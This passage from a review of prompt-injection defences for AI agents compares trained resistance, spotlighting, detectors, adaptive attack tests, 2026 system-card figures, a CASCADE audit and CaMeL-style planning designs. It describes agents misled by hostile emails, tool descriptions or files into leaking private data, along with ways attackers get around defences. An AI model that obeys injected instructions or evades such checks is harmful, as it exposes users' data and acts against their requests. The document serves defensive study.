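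Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to generate injections targeting sensitive information, placed them in realistic scenarios, and fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. SecurityWeek reported that, in an email scenario, one kind of adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole improvement.

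Google DeepMind reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks, but the small open models that Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned became noticeably worse at following legitimate instructions. The loss therefore seems to depend on the model and the training method.

Training may also protect a model mainly against attacks that resemble its training examples. In tests by Gong and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, resisted nearly all injections that pursued AgentDojo's own attack goals. It was much more likely to follow injected instructions to do the user's task slightly wrong.

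### Marking tool results as untrusted

A host can mark outside text without retraining the model, a method usually called spotlighting. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* describes it as adding structural delimiters that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The host also tells the model to treat anything between the delimiters as data, not commands. Other versions put a special character between all the words of the outside text, or encode the whole text. Encoding makes the boundary very clear, but the model must be able to read the encoded text accurately.

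Hines and colleagues, who introduced spotlighting at Microsoft in 2024, reported that it cut the success rate of fixed attacks on the GPT models of the time from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on the models' ordinary tasks. Results with simpler ways of marking data vary a lot by model. In the SEP tests, a prompt stating which part was data helped GPT-4 far more than it helped the open models.

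Google uses a related technique, "security thought reinforcement", in Gemini. It surrounds outside content with reminders to the model to keep to the user's task. Supabase similarly puts warnings around query results.

An MCP host can easily mark every tool result, since it can identify which text came from a tool. It usually can't give the colleague's note and the stranger's enquiry different marks, because both arrive in the same result. Marking also doesn't determine what the model should do when the user has asked it to act on a message. Marking only results does little against tool poisoning, because tool descriptions remain unmarked.

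### Detectors that read the text first

A detector examines outside text, then passes it on, removes part of it or blocks it. Simple detectors look for suspicious patterns, while others use a trained classifier or a second language model. Google's layered defences for Gemini include trained classifiers.

*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations* compared several detectors on 377 tool descriptions with injected instructions and 126 harmless ones. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose model to find and remove injected instructions. DataSentinel gives a model the untrusted text along with an instruction to repeat a secret string. It raises an alarm if the model does not repeat the string, since something in the text has probably diverted the model. A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict. The study's own method summarises a tool's code and checks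 whether the description matches it.

| Detector | Injected descriptions missed | Harmless descriptions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| DataSentinel, large version | 75.1% | 0.8% |
| DataSentinel, small version | 65.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for a verdict | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Comparison with the tool's code | 3.5% | 12.7% |

Qwen3-8B caught every attack by flagging nearly every description. It still had the second-highest accuracy, 77.1%, because three quarters of the descriptions were malicious. A detector that flagged all of them would have scored about 75%. The perplexity filter failed because the injected instructions were fluent English.

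These figures do not show how well the detectors would screen email. PromptArmor and DataSentinel were built for other kinds of text, and malicious instructions are harder to notice in a tool's description because it is supposed to contain instructions. Comparing a tool's description with its code does not help with email, because a message has no corresponding code. This method also requires the server's source code, which is not public for many remote servers.

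*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* reviews six other defences for MCP. Only three came with a usable false-alarm rate, and each team used its own data, so the results can't be ranked. They do show that the cost can be high:

- MCPShield raised the average protection rate against 76 malicious servers from about 10% to 95%. Depending on the model it ran on, it also refused between 2.4% and 29.4% of benign servers.
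- MINDGUARD, which inspects the model's attention, caught 91.2% of attacks with 0.9% false alarms at one setting. A looser setting raised false alarms to 38.9%. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run it.
- A combination of signed tool descriptions, checks by a language model and simple rules, by Jamshidi and colleagues, had a false-alarm rate of 21.6%. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 93.5% to 78.4%.

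### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A fixed test uses the same attacks against every defence, and they are not revised when they fail. Developers may also have trained their model or tuned their detector on similar examples. A real attacker can buy access to the same product, see which messages fail and revise them in private, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested several defences from other researchers alongside its own. According to SecurityBrief US, the simpler defences considerably reduced the success of basic attacks but did worse against attacks that adapted to them. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* therefore argues that testing with weak attacks shows little about how susceptible a system is.

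Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues made the same point on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacking twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including spotlighting, Meta-SecAlign and DataSentinel. Their adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The study changed what counts as a convincing test, though the models and defences it covered are now old.

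More recent adaptive tests give less extreme results. In *AutoDojo*, a detector that had stopped every fixed attack missed adaptive ones in fewer than one case in ten. Shilov and colleagues' attention gates failed about half the time, but only when the attacker had full access to the model and extra computation. Someone sending an email does not have that much access to a commercial model. So although fixed tests can understate the danger to a particular user, adaptive tests with unlimited attempts can overstate it.

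Model makers now use automated attacks to test their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to find weaknesses so that OpenAI can fix them before release. OpenAI wrote that its latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. In December 2025, OpenAI was still testing GPT-5.2 against injection attacks it described as "known".

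### Injection figures in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. These cards now include figures on prompt injection, but developers count different things.

Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depend on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one success in 200 would be practically certain, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

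In June, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Fable 5 that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario (Digital Applied, 2026). The 0.41% could be a share of attempts, which would mean an average of 0.8 successes per scenario, or a share of scenarios, which would mean that nearly all of them withstood every attempt. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

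TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August results from OpenAI's own test environments. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the two cheaper models. Only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol.

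According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection. That implies that 2.87% of attacks succeeded, a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol if the two tests were the same.

A search in December 2026 found no comparable figure in a 2026 model card from Google. In its earlier tests, Google prepared each injection without knowing the conversation it would enter, then measured how often the injection extracted sensitive information across many conversations.

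| Model | Test | Attack success rate | What counts as an attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | One try; the later figure is cumulative |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | One of 200 tries at a scenario |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, August | 3.77% | One attack in an OpenAI test environment |
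| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks, October | 2.87% | One attack in OpenAI's evaluation |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Email scenario, adaptive attack | 53.6% | One injection tried in one conversation |

Readers can't use the table to rank the companies, because the attacks, tools and counting methods all differ. Even one company's figures for one model vary. In June, OpenAI's card scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on function calls, according to the security company NeuralTrust. Those scores correspond to failure rates of 0% and 9%, and the August result, within six weeks, was 3.77%.

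Both companies have since published cards for newer models, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in September and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

The security company PromptArmor, which shares its name with the detector, publishes *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that uses long office tasks. The company describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding attacks that work. But if this description is right, a perfect score on the other benchmarks would not show that Gemini 4 Carbon is immune.

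### One detector, several detection rates

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence* shows how much a detector's score depends on decisions that papers seldom explain. Its two researchers audited CASCADE, a system they had built, using the individual records of a run in August 2026. CASCADE combines pattern-matching rules with a comparison against known examples, and can also query a small Llama 3 model. It allows a text, blocks it or refers it to a person.

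The test set had 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious. Most published scores require a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to decide whether a referral counts as a detection.

| Version | Attacks caught, counting referrals | Harmless texts flagged, counting referrals | Attacks blocked outright | Harmless texts blocked outright | All texts sent to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
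| Separate rule engine | 61.1% | 6.0% | 61.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| CASCADE without Llama 3 | 94.8% | 11.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 68.5% |
| CASCADE with Llama 3 | 94.8% | 11.7% | 42.3% | 4.7% | 38.6% |

Without Llama 3, the detection rate in the same run is 94.8% if referrals count as detections and 0.8% if they do not. A paper could accurately report that 94.8% of attacks were caught and 1.5% of harmless texts were blocked, but the two figures come from different ways of counting and together do not describe a usable system. The version with Llama 3 gives identical results if referrals count as detections, but it blocks thirty times as many texts. It consulted Llama 3 on about a third of the texts, which took an average of 2.5 seconds each.

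The 68.5% overstates how much work a person would have in practice, because most of the test texts were attacks. CASCADE without Llama 3 referred about 10% of the harmless texts. That would still be a lot of work for somebody who connected an assistant to save time on email.

Nearly two thirds of the texts consisted of another text placed inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitated exchanges with a tool. Four of the wrappers appeared only on malicious texts and contained suspicious wording of their own, while the fifth appeared only on harmless texts. A rule that checked only the wrapper would have caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms, more than the separate engine caught with its 93 patterns.

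Many texts appeared both with and without a wrapper, so the researchers could compare the two. CASCADE flagged 21.2% of harmless texts without the wrapper and only 3.2% of the same texts with it. Wrapping raised detection of malicious texts from 86.0% to 98.0%. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE caught 85.8% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless texts. Even these figures may overstate its performance, because the developers had used the same collection while building the system.

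CASCADE also did not work as documented. Without Llama 3, its main blocking rule took effect only among the first 48 texts. Every later block came from a component meant to check outgoing answers, which reacted to words such as "password" near the start of an incoming text. Of the 27 texts it blocked, 23 were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The low rate of harmless texts blocked outright therefore did not result from recognising injections.

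The audit shows that a headline rate is not enough to judge a detector. The researchers recommend also publishing the number of referrals, where the test data came from and separate results for each kind of text. Because the audit covered only one system, it cannot show that other detectors have the same faults.

### One hostile result in ten thousand

In ordinary use, hostile tool results are probably far rarer than in any of these test sets. Suppose that one result in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector has 99% sensitivity (it catches 99% of hostile results) and a 1% false-alarm rate. For every 10,000 results, the expected numbers are:

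- true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

The detector therefore raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. An assistant that reads 100 results a day would trigger about one false alarm a day and one true alarm every 100 days. A host that silently removed flagged messages would hide about one genuine email a day. If it asked the user each time, the user would soon learn that the warnings are nearly always wrong.

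CASCADE would do much worse in the same setting. At its measured rates, it would raise over 1,200 false alarms for each true one. On the test set, 94.9% of its alarms were correct, mainly because 70% of the texts were attacks.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published the real share of hostile results. If one result in 100 were hostile, the same detector would raise as many false alarms as true ones. A detector can still be worth running when most of its alarms are false, provided that a false alarm causes little disruption, for example if the host only asks for confirmation before the next outgoing message.

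### Detectors that follow a sequence of tool calls

In the GitHub demonstration, reading an issue, opening a private repository and creating a pull request were all legitimate actions, so a detector that examines one action at a time may flag none of them. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes watching the whole sequence.

ChainWatch would sit between the MCP client and its servers. For each call, it would record features such as the type of action, the sensitivity of the inputs and whether data crosses from one server to another. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unseen stages from a series of observations, would then assign the call to one of six attack stages, from exploring the available tools to sending data out. Five rules would check the last ten calls for suspicious patterns. One of them would block a call that sends sensitive data out soon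 after the agent has read it.

ChainWatch is a design that nobody has yet run. Narayan and colleagues worked through five known or illustrative attacks on paper, using feature values they chose themselves, and concluded that it would raise a critical alert in each. In their version of the GitHub case, the alert comes at the fourth call, when the agent tries to create the public pull request. ChainWatch has no measured detection or false-alarm rate because they found no existing dataset with suitable labelled sequences.

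Another limitation is that ChainWatch monitors only traffic between the client and MCP servers. In the Sentry case, the agent read the false error report through MCP but ran the attacker's code through its own command line, which ChainWatch would not monitor.

False alarms may be the harder problem. When a user asks an assistant to find an invoice and forward it to an accountant, the assistant reads private data and then sends it out, as in a data theft. To distinguish the two, a detector would need the user's request and the accountant's identity, and the tool calls alone may contain neither.

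## Tests of defences that limit what a misled agent can do

Even with training, marking and detection, a model may still follow an injected instruction. Other defences are designed for that case and use ordinary software outside the model to decide which tool calls go ahead. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks routes by which data could leave. More selective designs let the agent keep its tools but restrict what untrusted text can make it do with them.

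### Planning before reading

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL (2025), from a Google DeepMind team that included two of AgentDojo's creators. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it extends his 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request, without seeing what the tools return. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, reads that output. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it.

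Suppose the user types "summarise my unread email, then confirm the new time with whoever moved the meeting". CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The plan fetches the unread messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and extract an address and a time from the one about the meeting, sends a confirmation to that address, and displays the summaries.
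2. The interpreter fetches the three messages and labels their contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages, including the stranger's extra sentence, and returns the summaries, an address and a time. The interpreter stores these as variables, which inherit the untrusted label.
4. Before sending the confirmation, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that somebody has written for the email tool. The address came from untrusted text, so the interpreter sends the message only if the user already trusts that address. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user.

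The plan has no step that carries out the stranger's instruction, and the only model that reads the instruction has no tools. The instruction can still corrupt a value, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as the colleague's. The CaMeL paper identifies this weakness in Willison's original pattern, and the policy at step 4 is meant to guard against it.

These protections do not depend on how the stranger words the message. Untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, and an untrusted value cannot reach a tool whose policy forbids it. Both guarantees require the interpreter to track values correctly, and the second also requires a suitable policy.

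### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a paper from the security company SentinelAI. Later tests by other teams produced lower figures. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL completed 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40.4% with CaMeL and 70.2% without a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time.

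The results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to attack, show the differences between four such defences most clearly.

| Defence | How it restricts the agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No restriction | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Progent | Permits only calls that fit rules derived from the user's request | 63.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Compares each action with a planned sequence | 49.1% | 6.4% |
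| ROPE | Blocks a call if a sensitive input came from untrusted content | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan first, then checks where inputs came from | 26.3% | 0.0% |

ROPE looks like the best compromise, but four of its five developers also worked on *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be useful. The comparison also leaves out AgentDojo's office tasks, which involve email.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) included those tasks in *CaMeLoT*, running CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks, with no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. In 22 cases the plan ran but did not do what the user had asked, and in the other 26 the policies blocked the plan. CaMeL did better on office work, where it completed 28 of 40 tasks. A stronger planning model would probably fix some of the 22 failed plans. It would help less with the 26 blocked tasks, because many legitimate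 requests need a value from untrusted text.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effect of CaMeL's fixed plan from that of its policies. They tested two models with the policies on and off, running each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times per setting. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on each model with the policies on, and 32 on one model and 34 on the other with them off.

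Of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, 97 needed a tool call or file read that the user's plan would never contain, so the fixed plan should defeat two thirds of these attacks without any policy. It did better in the tests, where only 5 of the 622 attacks that ran to completion succeeded with the policies off. Turning the policies on stopped those 5, but also prevented the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it had completed without them. The policies would matter more against an attacker who knew that the plan was fixed and targeted the values used in the plan, but the tests used only AgentDojo's standard attacks.

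CaMeL was also significantly slower than prompts and filters when *ToolFence* (2026) measured it, partly because the model has to write a program where it would normally choose a tool.

For MCP, the need for policies may be a bigger obstacle than either drawback. Somebody has to write a policy for each sensitive tool, and MCP users can add a server with new tools at any time. *AutoDojo* did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, because that would have required extensive new policies. CaMeL had completed no tasks in AgentDyn's original evaluation.

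### Attacks that the plan leaves open

Some requests make the agent's action depend on untrusted text. If a user says "pay the attached invoice", the invoice determines the amount and the payee, and a false invoice can look exactly like a real one. The CaMeL team says its design is not meant to stop this kind of attack. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can mark an untrusted value as acceptable when the task requires it. Randori completed 31 to 36 of the 48 banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had written the file. When the researchers removed Randori's ability to approve untrusted values, the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks.

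An open-ended request can also remove the protection of a fixed plan. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could make any tool call specified in the file. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the calls.

Untrusted text can also affect which of a plan's existing steps an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Their planner writes branches in advance, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can draw a false cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent will click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A mail assistant whose plan was "if the message is urgent, notify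 my manager" would have the same weakness, since anyone can write an urgent message.

An attacker can also exploit the text that CaMeL finally shows the user, because tool policies don't apply to what the user does by hand. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary can repeat a hostile instruction from a document, and the user may then carry it out.

Finally, CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that it labels a variable as depending on a secret only when the program changes that variable. If a secret causes the program to leave a variable alone, the variable's value reveals something about the secret but carries no label. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made it trusted. A stranger's email never reaches the planner, so the stranger cannot request a program affected by these gaps, but the planner could write one by accident. The team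 has machine-checked proofs that rule out this class of mistake in the interpreter Randori runs on.

### Successors and deployment

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it may find a forbidden step only after running most of the plan. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, models every path the plan could take and checks them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

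CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects. The other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL's checks are still needed.

These systems are research prototypes, and their results come from benchmarks. The closest thing to a deployment is a set of protections for Chrome's browsing agent, which Google announced in December 2025 and based partly on the two-model pattern and CaMeL. A second model, isolated from raw web content, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. Chrome also limits which websites the agent may read and which it may act on during a task. The second model can misjudge an action, so its check does not provide CaMeL's guarantee, but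 nobody has to write a policy for every tool.

### Narrow permissions, and reading apart from sending

Limiting what the agent's account can do is a much older precaution. The NSA describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to act for them across public and private repositories. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, a credential that covered only the public repository would have prevented the attacker from reading anything private. The July specification supports this approach because it lets a server list only the tools that the caller's permissions allow. For example, a mail server could offer its sending tool only to users who had granted permission to send.

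Fixed permissions suit an agent that always does the same job. A general assistant needs different permissions for each request, so Progent derives its rules from the request and updates them as the agent works. This approach worked well in the tests in the table above but badly on AgentDyn. There, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent and 46.7% without a defence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.7% with Progent and 36.7% without a defence.

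Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Their patterns greatly reduce risk by preventing an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, a limit the researchers openly accept. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) is a rule of thumb that makes a similar trade-off. It says that an unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, reach private data, and change things or communicate with the outside. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers an agent that deletes messages without leaking them.

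For email, the simplest version is an assistant that can read messages and save drafts but cannot send email. The user sends each draft from their usual mail program. A hostile message can still corrupt a draft, but no data leaves until the user sends it, provided that the host also blocks links, images and other routes for leaking data.

Even when the work is split between a reading agent and a sending agent, an injected instruction can reach the sending agent in a free-text summary from the reading agent. The NSA warns about chains like this, in which one agent's output becomes another's instructions. To keep such instructions out, the reading agent would have to pass on something narrower, such as a message number and a choice from a fixed list.

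### Whether people notice a bad request

Most of these designs fall back on asking the user. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client display the call's inputs before sending them. Many of the open-source hosts in Majeed and colleagues' survey had no approval step.

There is little evidence on how well people use these prompts. The Anthropic figures above show that many users, especially experienced ones, approve everything automatically. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among its limitations, and Willison worries that people who see constant requests will end up agreeing to all of them. He gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. None of this measures how often someone who reads an approval prompt spots an injected request.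 An experiment would have to mix rare injected requests into days of ordinary ones, because people who know they are in a security test will look more carefully.

The CaMeLoT results give a rough idea of how often confirmation prompts would interrupt users. CaMeL's policies blocked 26 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attacker present. If the host asked the user each time instead of blocking, more than a quarter of tasks would produce at least one prompt, all false alarms. Tallam and Miller suggest allowing low-risk reads, asking for a light confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and keeping the strictest checks for irreversible or external actions. They did not test the scheme on users.

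User approval also may not cover everything a server can do. The NSA notes that a server can often change its abilities after the user has approved it, without triggering a new prompt.

#### When a widget is beside the prompt

An approval prompt gives the user a reason to stop and check, but a widget next to it can make checking seem unnecessary. Suppose an invoice widget displays a familiar supplier's name and the amount due, while the host asks whether to pay an account number. The user probably does not know the supplier's account number, so they will rely on the widget to decide. The server supplies the widget, so a malicious server can use it to get the payment approved. Even if the server is honest, the widget's text may come from whoever sent the invoice.

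A click inside a widget is even weaker evidence of consent, because the server's developer writes the button's label and chooses the tool call it triggers, and nothing forces the two to match. A host that treated the click as approval would let the server both request the action and report that the user approved it. OpenAI tells developers to use the host's own confirmation prompts for destructive actions, which at least lets the host control what the user is asked.

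The prompt would be informative only if it appeared outside the widget's frame and showed the inputs that the host is about to send. Showing where each input came from would also help. The user would learn much more from "Send to this address, which came from a message by someone you have never written to" than from the address alone. A host with CaMeL's labels could produce that sentence, but an ordinary host could not, because it keeps no record of where inputs came from. Even with this information, the user would be trusting the server to do what its tool's name suggests.

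### Whether a state handle is a stolen credential

State handles, which replaced sessions in July 2026, are identifiers that the model copies from one call to the next. Kale argues that they let planted text serve as a stolen credential, because anyone who can insert a handle into the conversation or read one there can use it. By this argument, a hostile support ticket would be enough.

The specification's guidance on handles partly addresses this problem. If a server requires a login, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it. If a server has no login, the guidance allows the handle to be a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, but it should be hard to guess and should expire.

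A shopping server, which is also the specification's example, shows how much depends on that check.

| Attack | Server that checks the caller on every call | Server without a login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger learns the handle of the user's basket | The server refuses the stranger, whose account does not own the basket | The stranger can use the basket until the handle expires |
| A stranger plants the handle of their own basket, and the model uses it | The server refuses the call, because the user does not own that basket | The user's items go into the stranger's basket |
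| A stranger's text leads the model to use the wrong one of the user's own baskets | The server accepts the call | The server accepts the call |

Kale's claim is therefore correct for servers that have no login or skip the check, but wrong as a general statement about the protocol. Making a handle hard to guess does not help much against injection, because the attacker would read or plant the handle rather than guess it.

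The guidance on handles is only advice on tool design, but the specification separately requires servers to implement proper access controls. A server that has logins but lets one user act on another's handle would arguably break that rule. Servers without a login remain exposed. In one of Padilla's runs, about a quarter of the servers had tools that needed no credentials, though many of those may keep no state worth stealing. Kale reports no incident or test. His remedy, validating the handle on every request, is also the specification's. The main change is that the model carries the identifier in its context window, where a stranger's text can influence how the model uses it.

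Neither remedy affects the last row, because the user is allowed to use both baskets and the server has no basis for refusing. This is the confused deputy problem again, and only a defence with access to what the user asked for can catch it.

### Who has to act

In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sorted 49 attacks by which of six layers of an MCP system should stop them first: the model's provider, the host, the client software, the server, the network connection, or the registries that distribute servers. They also judged which of these attacks each of 13 existing defences could address.

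Coverage was best at the registry layer, where one product addressed every listed attack. At the host layer, the best product addressed 5 of 13 attacks (38%), and none of the 13 defences addressed attacks that redirect the agent's sequence of tool calls. CaMeL's fixed plan was designed to address these attacks, but the survey doesn't include CaMeL. The network layer had little protection. Only one product had any coverage there according to the paper's text, but three did according to its table.

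These percentages describe what each defence was designed to cover, since Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not run the products against attacks. In their taxonomy, the model's provider is the first line of defence against prompt injection. David C's argument and CaMeL's design both support giving the host that role instead, because the host can limit the damage even when the model fails.

Official advice differs mainly in its audience. The NSA's May 2026 paper is for organisations that adopt MCP and developers who build with it. OpenAI's guidance is for people who write servers and widgets for ChatGPT. Google's Chrome announcement describes what Google does as the maker of a host.

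| Measure | Who has to act | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request and grant the narrowest permissions | Server author, and whoever connects the account | NSA, OpenAI |
| Check the caller's permissions on every call | Server author | OpenAI, MCP specification |
| Keep tools for private data apart from tools for public data | Organisation | NSA |
| Filter outgoing connections | Organisation | NSA |
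| Show a call's inputs and ask before sensitive actions | Host | MCP specification |
| Compare each action with the user's goal | Host | Google |

Some of the advice protects better than the rest against a misled model. OpenAI tells server authors to validate inputs even when the model supplied them, which works whatever the model has read. It also suggests putting warnings such as "do not use to delete records" in tool descriptions, but a misled model can ignore them. The NSA recommends scanning tool outputs for injected instructions and restricting outgoing traffic. The traffic restrictions still work when the scan misses something. The NSA also cautions that security proxies built for MCP are immature.

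The NSA's strongest measures are meant for organisations with their own networks and staff. Someone who connects a mailbox to a chat program at home cannot install a filtering proxy or rewrite the server, but they can disconnect unused servers, choose read-only access where a server offers it, and leave approval prompts on. Any other protection depends on the host, the only party that has the user's request, the stranger's message and the pending tool call together.
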